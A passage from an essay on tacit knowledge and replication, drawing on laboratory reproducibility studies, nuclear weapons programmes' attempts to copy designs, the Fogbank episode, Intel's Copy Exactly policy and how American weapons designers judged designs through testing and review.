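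When emails and phone calls fail, replicators can visit the original laboratory or invite someone from it, as Bissell (2013) recommended in *The Risk of the Replication Drive*. The drug company Amgen had confirmed only 11 percent of the cancer papers it checked, although it had tried to contact the authors and exchange materials. Bissell guessed that the share might be much higher if companies sent people to the original laboratories. But some discrepancies have nothing to do with technique. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* describes how laboratories at Brown and Johns Hopkins universities used breast cancer cells from the same supplier's lot, with common written procedures and formal training, yet their cells responded differently to the hormone estradiol. The differences remained when one person at Brown examined both sets of cells. The laboratories would not have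 found the cause by watching each other work, because it lay in the cells, although the standard identity test had shown them to be the same.

Three American laboratories that test whether chemicals lengthen roundworms' lives had more success with written procedures. When they first compared notes, they found extensive differences in how they prepared the growth medium, raised the bacteria that the worms eat, and handled the worms. They needed more than a year of pilot experiments, and discussion of methods "in excruciating detail", to remove almost all the systematic differences in survival. The laboratories' leaders, Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, described this work in a commentary quoted in the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*.

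Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, report on 22 strains of worm studied in three laboratories. Across 21,143 observations, average lifespan did not differ between the laboratories, although some strains did somewhat better in one laboratory than in another. *Stochasticity in dietary restriction-mediated lifespan outcomes in Drosophila* reports similar success with fruit flies, whose median lifespans were 53.7 and 53.1 days in two laboratories that used the same protocols and suppliers.

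A written protocol can make different laboratories' results agree, at least when its writers are experts who will use it themselves and have time to compare everything they do. The worm researchers did not find out which of the shared details mattered, because they standardised all of them without testing each one. The protocol also did not remove the variation within each laboratory. Repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as switching to another species. In 25 tests of one strain, the worms were short-lived in 13 and long-lived in 12. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the experimenter and the batch of reagents, but did not find the cause. If the cause is a condition nobody has thought to record, the protocol leaves it out because nobody knows about it.

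### Whether detailed protocols have narrowed the gap

After well-known findings failed to replicate in the early 2010s, many psychologists began to publish their materials, data and procedures in full. If authors mostly omit details through lack of space or effort, full publication should have made experiments much easier to repeat. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 Dutch replication projects through interviews and documents, and watched researchers at work in six of them.

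Many of the researchers had expected to follow the original instructions but could not. One said that the original paper reported its methods well, but that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. This is weak evidence about newer protocols, because many of the original studies were old. A laboratory manager's experience is better evidence. He worked on replications across several laboratories, using protocols written to current standards, and still had to ask the authors for clarification by email or video. This took much less time than Checkhov's two weeks in Glasgow, which suggests that detailed protocols do help with matters that an author can explain when asked.

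Written descriptions helped less with skills that people had to see or practise. In one study, the experimenter had to put participants under stress by being strict and cold. A new assistant learned to do this by copying her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants to learn how it felt. In another study, a researcher told an assistant to practise with the eye tracker on a roommate until she got a feeling for it, and gave her three phone numbers in case of trouble.

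The replicators also tried to write down in advance what would count as a successful replication, partly to avoid the experimenter's regress. One team was repeating a study in which 98 percent of participants had behaved as predicted. Its members argued over whether to require 75 or 50 percent, and settled on 75 after discussing what journal reviewers would accept. In a project across several laboratories, the researchers agreed about the data but disagreed about whether they had replicated the study. One thought the results strongly favoured the original, while another insisted on the criteria they had registered, which some of the laboratories had not met.

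Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not count how many projects needed the original authors' help, or compare old protocols with new ones, so their study cannot show how far the gap has narrowed. The study does show a drawback of writing everything down. One researcher, who was recording her procedure in detail and adding photographs of the materials, doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to work through it all.

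## How far craft knowledge can be written down

Some governments that wanted nuclear weapons obtained a detailed description of one that had already worked. They had a strong incentive to seek complete instructions, which a physicist writing a journal article has little reason to provide. They also had far more money and staff than a university laboratory, so their attempts to copy the weapon tested written instructions under better conditions than the laser case did.

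MacKenzie and Spinardi reason that if explicit knowledge is enough, a team that knows ordinary physics and has a detailed diagram and the right materials should find it straightforward to build the design. If tacit knowledge matters, they expect that the team must recreate it, which may be no easier than creating it the first time, and the result may differ from the original.

### Copying a weapon that had worked

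The wartime American atomic bomb project is the natural comparison. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of design. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

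The same physicists badly underestimated what it would take to build the weapon, but they could tell from theory that it would work. A Harvard chemist had argued that an atomic weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. The physicists calculated that it could be at least a thousand times as powerful, and they were right.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates of later programmes. These are the five with the best documentation:

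| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Contact with an earlier successful team? | Tried to copy an earlier weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team's work comes closest to a test of whether a weapon can be built from documents alone. Nobody on the team had worked at Los Alamos. They had the description and diagram that Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence, and they decided that copying the American weapon would be safer than relying on their own design. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his team had to repeat all the calculations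 and experiments. The description still saved some work, because the team could concentrate on fewer approaches than the Americans had pursued.

Khariton had some reason to play down how much a spy had helped his team. A team with stolen papers also has to check that they are genuine, so it might repeat the experiments even if the papers left nothing out. The repetition therefore doesn't show how much was missing from the description. The trouble with manufacturing is better evidence of a gap, because Khariton's scientists had little experience of production and the project had to bring in senior engineers to run it.

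Besides documents, the British had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. Back in Britain, these scientists helped to compile a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the parts and explain the principle, but they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did, and knowing what a finished part should be like didn't tell them how to make it. An early plan for all British atomic research, including reactors, had allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone.

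The British weapon also ended up different from the American one. Its designers changed the plan in 1950 because they thought the American arrangement was unsafe for the way they meant to carry the weapon, and they changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi count this as a failure to duplicate the original, but it happened at least partly because the designers wanted a different weapon.

American officials said that China had given Pakistan detailed plans of a weapon China had tested successfully in 1966, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of the design. One official compared the plans to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that the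 gift hardly sped Pakistan up. If China did supply the uranium, a shortage of material cannot explain the delay. But this case depends on what officials told reporters, and outsiders cannot check how complete the plans were.

Iraq had no proven design to copy, so its nuclear weapons programme is a test of whether published research and purchased equipment can replace experience. The programme began in the mid-1970s with high priority and ample money. The Iraqis searched the literature thoroughly, acquired relevant computer programs and bought much of the equipment they wanted from Western companies. When international inspectors examined the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five designs on paper but no final one. An American weapons designer judged all of them primitive, though each was better than the last. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the slow progress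 to a lack of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and other governments had intercepted some of the purchases.

### Other explanations for the delays

Each of the five programmes in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs. This usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. One American site employed 45,000 people at the peak of its construction. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they cannot know how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The programmes also differed in urgency and resources. In Britain, for example, other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Britain had both contact and a weapon to copy, yet took as long as France, which had neither, so the dates in the table can prove little.

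The US government founded the Livermore laboratory in California in September 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Livermore could draw on the American stock of nuclear material, and staff with clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, still failed. The first did so little damage that the tower holding the device was left standing. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it was founded.

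Dennis treats Livermore as an excellent example of what documents leave out, but it is a poor test of copying existing designs because the laboratory deliberately avoided repeating Los Alamos's work and tried unfamiliar materials instead. It is better evidence about judging new designs, since capable physicists, few of whom had designed a weapon before, had full access to the written record and still went ahead with two designs that failed.

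Abroad, by contrast, the first tests all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their own view. If crucial knowledge could pass only from person to person, teams without that contact should have failed more often. This record makes success look somewhat easier than it was, because it leaves out programmes that never reached a test, such as Iraq's. The successful teams had also spent years testing components, partly because the material for a full test was so expensive. Even so, before these teams set off their first complete weapon, they correctly predicted from calculations and component tests that it would work.

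Every later team also knew that the task was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare them to a child who has seen an older sibling ride a bicycle and so doesn't give up after a few falls. After 1945 the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. The British test of 1952 helped persuade the French that a country of their size could manage it. This knowledge can be written in one sentence, and it may have been more useful than much of the detail, since governments then knew that the expense would not be wasted. People reviewing a new kind of design don't yet know that it is possible.

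A programme without contact with weapons designers did not have to rely on documents alone, because it could still learn practical skills from people in related work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programmes. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. South Africa, which later built and then dismantled nuclear weapons, had five laboratory heads who had trained at the same American laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi also list civilian nuclear power and conventional military work as sources of relevant skill.

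The first designers might also have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, rather than tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record is against this, but only tentatively, because historians had not been looking for the distinction. They also found that moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs required less tacit knowledge. Three of the four countries that followed the United States made that move faster than the Americans had, and the designers they interviewed were more confident in explicit knowledge for this step.

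This mixed evidence best fits Dennis's conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. The record does not show how many of the years went into relearning skills.

### Three physicists with a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began what became known as the Nth Country Experiment, to find out how much a country could do without secret knowledge. The Pentagon wanted to know how many more countries might acquire nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons. They could use only unclassified sources. By 1967, after three years of part-time work, they had submitted a design.

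Nobody built or tested the design. Government agencies sent the three on a tour to present their work, and after the last briefing a Livermore weapons designer told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. So the evidence that the design would have worked is a review on paper by people with long experience of real tests. They were probably well placed to judge, since they knew that this general kind of design could work.

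Experienced weapons designers also helped during the project. When the three physicists wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing and gave the description to an intermediary. The designers, whose names the physicists never learned, calculated the result and sent it back. A country working alone would have had to run such experiments itself or trust its own calculations. The answers may therefore have given the physicists some benefit from the designers' experience, although they never worked with the designers in person.

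Nautilus concludes that lack of access to fissile material, not lack of scientific know-how, held countries back. The experiment supports this for design, but it provides no evidence about manufacture because the three never had to make the weapon. The Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with manufacture. These results are compatible if design and manufacture are treated as separate tasks. Beginners may be able to learn enough from a library to draw a credible design, and experts may be able to recognise it as credible, but both would still need new skills to build it.

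Experts have disagreed about how much skill it would take to build a crude nuclear weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with the necessary material could do it with little special skill. Edward Teller, a prominent American weapons physicist, dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that written instructions could describe the necessary operations clearly, but that the work was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out the easier route, because no one was known to have tried it.

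### The United States fails to copy itself

Foreign teams might struggle with a description because they don't share its writers' background. But the American nuclear weapons complex struggled even with its own description of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in some of its warheads. It had made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

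GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, had few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and workers had dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the highest risks in the programme. It considered an alternative that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already concluded that this assumption is often wrong.

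In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in the final batches of new Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop an alternative material after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

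The engineers eventually traced the problem to modern cleaning processes, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed in order to work properly. According to MSDN Magazine (2016), they had spent months trying to understand why the new material performed poorly. Los Alamos explained the episode in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, just as some of the laser builders had not known that their short leads did.

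Old records may still have helped. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and not a strong source, reports that the engineers learned from the few surviving notes that the original team had run into the same problems. If that is right, the useful part of the notes was the record of what went wrong, which people tend to leave out of a manual once the process works.

The NNSA denied forgetting the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting production from scratch, made worse by retirements. The title of the Los Alamos article is hard to reconcile with that denial. But the agency could have kept the recipe and still lacked the knowledge it needed, because the recipe had never mentioned the impurity.

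Poor management also contributed to the delay. The new plant opened about a year late, and GAO noted that this matched the delay in the warhead almost exactly. The NNSA had planned to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, but moved money to other programmes. With another year of trial production, the engineers might have found the problem without delaying anything. By spring 2008 the agency was making Fogbank successfully, so the missing knowledge could be recovered, but this required experiments on the material itself.

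Written records can also preserve requirements that no longer apply. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA tested it under conditions taken from military requirements of the 1960s. The military no longer used those conditions, but nothing in the written requirement showed whether the reason for it still held. The NNSA learned of the change only after two years, and revising the requirement took two more. Meanwhile, the agency spent time and money developing a new material to meet it.

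### Too expensive to write down, or impossible

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argued that people could write down most of the knowledge they call tacit, but don't because it would cost more than it is worth to them. Writing it down often requires a new vocabulary and a model of how the thing works, which are expensive to develop. The expense is easier to justify when many people will use the result and the practice is stable. They also warned against assuming that a group that works without a manual relies on tacit knowledge, because its members may have learned from one long ago and stopped consulting it.

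A manual is worthwhile for the field as a whole when it saves its readers more time in total than it took to write. One that takes a year to write and saves each reader six months meets that test with three readers. But the time saved goes to other people, who may be the writers' rivals. The laser builders of the early 1970s were in roughly this position. The same problem helps explain why so few Fogbank records survived, since the people who made the material had no further orders to prepare for.

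Some of the missing know-how that delayed nuclear programmes was easy to write down. Carrigan describes engineers in Iran who had all the information they thought they needed, but whose machines kept breaking for no reason they could find. They eventually traced the failures to a simple precaution that technicians were not taking when they handled the parts, which anyone who knew about it could have explained in a line. Carrigan estimates that they lost weeks of work as well as the machines.

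The Fogbank impurity is harder for the economists to fit into their theory, because nobody could have written it down at any price until somebody discovered it. They could reply that discovery is part of the cost of codification, and that the NNSA could have found the impurity earlier by paying for a proper study of the process. This saves the theory but greatly weakens it, because any missing knowledge then counts as knowledge that somebody declined to pay for. Such a study can also be absurdly expensive. A process with 20 features, each present or absent, has 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million. Engineers can test the features one at a time in about 20 runs, but they will miss any that matter only in combination.

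Stephen Turner, the critic of Collins's collective knowledge, also doubted that there is a single body of tacit knowledge to write down. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he argued that people can perform alike without sharing any hidden knowledge, because each has learned from different experiences and may have formed different habits that produce similar results. In *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), he described explanation as something people improvise for a particular listener, to supply whatever that listener needs in order to follow. On this view, no manual can be complete for everyone, since its author cannot foresee what every reader will lack. Turner's view also helps explain how people can learn without a master. A Soviet engineer could succeed with a different skill from an American engineer's, as long as it produced a working part.

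### Building the skill into a machine

A machine can sometimes replace a skill that no one has ever described. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory typically had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later standardised the method, and laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. The same happened with particle accelerators. In the 1930s, groups often could not build a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his laboratory had published many papers. Companies now sell accelerators for industrial use.

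Computers have taken over calculations that large teams once did by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi call technology bought for such work a black box, because the buyer does not need to understand what is inside. They concede that black boxes make it easier to develop weapons, but Iraq bought many of them and still lacked people who could make them work together. Some of the skill had moved to the manufacturers, but buyers still needed to know what to use the machines for and whether to trust the results.

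This route also depends on demand. Thousands of laboratories wanted PCR, so a company had good reason to develop a reliable machine, but hardly anyone makes Fogbank. Training a machine learning model on examples of the work may capture some skills at lower cost. But, as Thornton objected about the robot cyclist, a machine's ability to do something doesn't change what people know.

### Copying everything

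Semiconductor companies face the Fogbank problem whenever they move a production process to a new factory. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and small differences between factories can reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. Intel's engineers used to improve equipment and procedures as they moved a process, and new factories often took a long time to match the old yields. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, described in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). The new factory copies everything that might affect the process, including details that nobody has a particular reason to think important. Engineers then compare measurements from the two factories and track down any mismatch. Later improvements need joint approval, so that the factories stay alike.

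The policy makes sense because many harmless-looking changes can add up to a serious risk. Suppose a new factory makes 100 small changes, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing damage. The chance that at least one does damage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An engineer could justify each change separately and still expect at least one to do damage. The new cleaning process for the Fogbank ingredients was this kind of change, and any reviewer would have been inclined to approve it.

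Copy Exactly lets a company transfer knowledge that nobody has put into words, or even noticed. The laboratories that standardised their worm experiments did much the same. But the company copies useless features along with the essential ones, learns little about which features matter, and has to resist improvements that would probably have been fine. The method also requires a working original. The NNSA could not have copied its old plant exactly, because workers had taken most of it apart.

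The effort needed to write craft knowledge down depends mainly on what has to happen first. Someone who knows a handling precaution has to mention it. A manual skill takes practice to pass on, or engineers who can replace it with a machine. An unnoticed condition such as the Fogbank impurity has to be found by experiment, often after something has gone wrong. The copying record is less informative about what Collins calls collective knowledge, because the physicists in these programmes had broadly similar scientific training and could fill many gaps in a description without noticing.

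## How nuclear weapons designers judge a design

The laser builders and the foreign weapons programmes were mostly trying to reproduce something that already worked. American weapons designers also had to decide whether untried designs would work, and until 1992 they could find out by exploding a device. Their experience is better evidence about judging a design on paper than those attempts at copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, and asked how they knew what would work.

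The interviews covered only unclassified matters and focused on how designers work, not on the features of any weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi used snowball sampling, as Collins had, and started with staff well known outside the laboratories, so the sample leans towards senior figures. They showed interviewees the quotations they wanted to use, and three people withdrew permission. Their account therefore largely describes the work as its most successful practitioners saw it.

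### An early misjudgment

The theoretical physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos. Teller recalled that Wigner thought the only difficulty was producing the plutonium, and that with enough of it, "it would be easy and obvious to put together an atomic bomb." The laboratory's founders similarly underestimated the work of designing a bomb, planning for only 43 people.

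Part of the growth to about 3,000 came from a later decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, but much of it came from tasks that had looked routine. The physicists expected to get one essential component from the armed forces, found that nobody made anything suitable, and had to design it themselves. In the first half of 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the new reactors differed crucially from the tiny laboratory samples they had planned around. That July they gave up their intended design for the plutonium weapon, and others had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign as director.

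More theory would not have prevented Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, from making this mistake. Some of what he missed was a fact about a material that barely existed yet, so no expert could have told him.

The physicists working on the replacement design were short of skill as well as facts. The design required hydrodynamics, the study of how materials flow, and their early work in the field "suffered from being too formal and mathematical." Geoffrey Taylor, a member of the British delegation, had immense experience of such problems, and most of the simple, intuitive arguments that helped the others understand them reportedly came from discussions with him. Taylor had never seen a weapon of this kind, so his judgment must have carried over from related problems. The laboratory still checked it with months of calculation and experiment.

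### Predict, test, adjust

By the late 1980s designers worked with computer programs they called codes, which were typically 100,000 to a million lines long. Most of the physics in a code was well established, but it was hard to work out what that physics implied for a particular device. One designer said that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them," so whoever wrote a code had to decide what to approximate and what to leave out. By one estimate the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

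A designer ran the code to predict the yield, the energy the explosion releases. The laboratory then exploded the device and measured the yield, with some margin of error. The interviewees said that tests "almost never hit the predicted numbers exactly." They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it.

Next the designers adjusted the code. Theory could not supply all the numbers the code needed, so they chose values that made its results match the measurements. They did not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. This was easier than predicting the next test, and a weaker check, because designers who already knew the results could keep adjusting the code until it matched them.

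The designers also learned things that they did not put into the code. After comparing many predictions with test results, they had a sense of which outputs to trust for which kinds of device. They learned this much as Polanyi's medical student learns to diagnose, but from far fewer cases.

People seldom argued after a nuclear test about whether the device had worked, just as the beam showed whether Collins's laser worked. Designers did argue about why a device had failed, and the wiser ones knew that a success did not prove their understanding correct.

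### One result, several explanations

A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and a device with instruments in the most interesting places would not work. Most of the designers' data was therefore what one of them called an "integrated result," the sum of everything that happened over a short period. Several models could fit the same result, and a model that fitted could be badly wrong in other circumstances. The designer added that nobody knew in advance which ones.

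A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the yield is the product of two quantities, x and y, that nobody can measure separately, and a test gives a yield of 12. One model takes x to be 3 and y to be 4, while another takes x to be 2 and y to be 6, so both match the test. If cold weather lowers x by 1, the first model predicts a yield of 2 × 4 = 8 and the second predicts 1 × 6 = 6. Repeating the original test would not show which model is right. To find out, designers would have to test the device in the cold or find a way to measure x.

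The laboratories knew about this problem and used 10 to 30 percent of American tests to study the physics rather than try out a weapon. Even so, designers said that a code would sometimes give the right answer without anyone knowing why. An overseer who checks a model only against past results cannot tell whether it matched them for the right reasons.

More testing could have reduced the uncertainty, but tests were expensive and politically sensitive. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, wrote that a weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in a 20-year life. Even if ten identical tests all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The tests were not identical, and designers also had to consider temperature, ageing and variations in manufacture, so they relied on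 judgment where test data were lacking.

### How designers learned to judge

The interviewees said that a new designer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put the total at about seventy.

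One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but found he could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic." This could mean that words cannot capture the knowledge, or that the field was changing faster than one person could write. In the second case, a larger effort might have recorded more of it.

Younger designers learned by working alongside older ones. They took their simulations and their interpretations of experiments to seniors who had been through many tests. No design went into production without intensive review. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that of every twenty things people proposed, "maybe one" would reach a full nuclear test. The designer had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals. Air Force Magazine (2000) calls nuclear tests the "crucial audition" for a designer and quotes a remark that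 people made and broke their careers at the test site.

The one-in-twenty figure cannot show how good the reviewers were. The laboratories could run only a limited number of tests, so the reviewers would have had to turn down most proposals even if nearly all would have worked. They also could not learn from the other nineteen, because nobody built them.

Colleagues in one laboratory may share blind spots. The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore gave each a reason to look for faults in the other's work. Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that to learn what was wrong with a project at one laboratory, he would ask people at the other. He was talking about large research facilities, not weapons. A rival can be unfair, but one with the same training can ask questions that an outsider would not think of.

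Many of the designers' judgments were never tested. The thousands of parts in a weapon inevitably picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. Instead, the factories sent the designers reports on damaged parts and asked them to decide whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. This gave them a lot of practice making decisions but few chances to discover that a decision was wrong.

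Miller and colleagues give another example, in which internal parts of the warhead for the Polaris A3 missile were corroding and designers feared that this would reduce its yield. The designers corrected the problem without a new test, using calculations and their experience of something similar in another weapon. Miller and colleagues present this as a success for judgment based on testing. It may well have been, but no explosive test of a corrected warhead confirmed it.

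### Livermore's first designs

Livermore's early designers were capable and had Los Alamos's documents, but they had little of this experience, and some of their early tests failed. In the first failure, the test tower survived the explosion. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield.

About forty people from Berkeley formed the core of the staff, and around twenty of them had recently finished their doctorates. Los Alamos handed over its data as the rules required and gave some technical help, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, which made it harder to work together in person.

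The failures could also be due to the novelty of the designs, which Livermore had deliberately sought in the hope of making weapons smaller. Experienced designers might have failed with them too. The failures would be strong evidence for designers' judgment if designers at Los Alamos had looked at the plans and predicted that the devices would fizzle, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report no such prediction.

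By 1956, about four years after Livermore opened, people were beginning to trust it as a design organisation. Later designers thought a newcomer needed five years to learn the work, which is close to that. The comparison is loose because a whole laboratory was learning at once, but by then the staff had seen several of their own predictions fail.

### Close to the cliff

American designers were under pressure to make weapons smaller and lighter for the same yield, partly because the military asked for it and partly because the two laboratories were competing. This pushed designs towards what some designers called "the cliff," the region where a small change in conditions causes a large drop in performance. In a hydrogen bomb, a first explosion has to set off a second, much larger one. The loss may be small if the first is slightly weaker than planned, but most of the yield disappears if it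 is too weak to ignite the second.

The less room a design leaves for error, the more accurate the predictions must be. Suppose predictions of the first explosion's strength are correct to within 25 percent about 95 percent of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the second explosion will still ignite when the first is 40 percent weaker than predicted, fewer than one design in a thousand will fail. If the design can tolerate a shortfall of only 10 percent, about one in five will fail, even though the predictions are just as accurate.

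The same reasoning helps explain why designers were often right about a new device the first time. According to Miller and colleagues, a first version usually relied on established technology and had generous margins, and senior designers had reviewed it. Performance sometimes fell short later, when designers trimmed the margins to suit a particular weapon or tried the device in extreme conditions.

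The W80, a warhead for air-launched cruise missiles, was ready for deployment when the laboratory gave it a final test at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. To the designers' surprise, the warhead's first explosion produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the second. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and neither computer modelling nor non-nuclear tests at the same low temperature had revealed a problem. The designers changed the warhead, and it passed another cold test. In 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a calculation from basic physics.

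People with long testing experience had approved this design after far more than a paper review, and they were wrong about one condition. This is a single case, chosen by authors who wanted testing to continue, but it fits the problem of models that give similar results under tested conditions and different results elsewhere.

Everyone involved concedes that experienced judgment is needed for designs near the cliff, the point where performance drops sharply. The need is more debatable for larger and simpler weapons, because much of the physics is "quite forgiving," as one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi. This may be why other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, although most of their designers had never tested a weapon. It also suggests that a reviewer can compensate for lack of experience by insisting on wide margins. An outside committee that studied the laboratories in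 1987 agreed that they could build sturdier warheads if the military made this a priority, though the warheads would be larger and heavier and have lower yields. But a wide margin helps only if somebody knows roughly where the cliff is, and the W80's designers mistakenly thought they knew.

### Three years without tests

The United States stopped testing at the end of October 1958 and resumed in 1961, after the Soviet Union did. Los Alamos Science (1983) reports that the laboratories made substantial progress in mathematical modelling during the pause. The specialists had little else to work on. According to Time's *The Atom*, they got everything they could out of old data and developed theories they could not check, and some drifted into other fields.

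Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to rely on the codes more as the pause in testing went on. "You start[ed] to believe your calculations," one said, and young people "really believe them if the old timers have left." The codes had improved, but nobody had shown that they deserved the extra trust, and the tests that used to contradict them had stopped.

Designers lost this confidence after testing resumed. They had begun to doubt how well they had modelled the effects of radioactive decay in one ingredient of their weapons, so the laboratories arranged an underground test to check. The test showed that they had severely underestimated these effects, which cast doubt on many deployed weapons. The designers now understand the problem well, but they admit that weapons of that period were more forgiving than later ones.

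According to Miller and colleagues, seven new designs entered service during the pause in testing. After testing resumed, the laboratories realised that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further tests could resolve. But half of the ten further designs deployed by 1964 also developed such problems, a higher proportion than among those already in service. The laboratories may have done some of the work on these ten designs during the pause, so the pause may have contributed to their problems too. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the problems would have arisen without it.

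Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at Livermore, offered a different explanation in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to another analyst's report on these problems. He argued that the laboratories had deployed three of the troubled designs without adequate testing, and he saw this as a reason not to worry about properly tested weapons. His explanation also makes these cases more relevant to paper review, because people approved the three designs after too few tests and later found problems.

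During the pause, analysts also found by calculation a danger that earlier tests had missed, although they needed old test results both to find it and to fix it. Shortly after testing stopped, they reviewed recent data on the safety of a new bomb, the B28. They realised that the safety tests had not covered the worst case, and that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion. The government slowed production drastically until the laboratory could switch to a safer design, which it chose using data from an earlier test.

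Miller and colleagues concluded from this episode that designers' judgment might fade in as little as three to five years without tests. A single pause is limited evidence for this. Some senior people left before the pause ended, so the laboratories may have lost judgment mainly through departures, rather than because the designers who stayed got worse at predicting. Better pay or more interesting work might persuade designers to stay, but only new results could keep their judgment from fading.

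The episode also provides little evidence of how often ageing causes problems. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories fired roughly one weapon from current production each year, and the National Academies note that the designers never attributed an unexpected result to ageing. But almost all of these weapons were newly made, so the tests could hardly have detected the effects of ageing.

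### The designers' interest in testing

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that readers may want to take the designers' testimony "with a pinch of salt." Some of it came from a campaign against a test ban, and some may have been self-justification by an elite whose occupation was under threat. The threat was real. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes tests as Livermore's main product, since other sites manufactured the weapons.

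MacKenzie and Spinardi reply with evidence from other countries' programmes, which does not depend on what American designers said about themselves. This is a reasonable step, but that evidence is mostly about making weapons, not about whether experts need experience of testing to judge a design. Where it does bear on judging, it suggests that they don't need it, at least for simple weapons, because the first tests succeeded.

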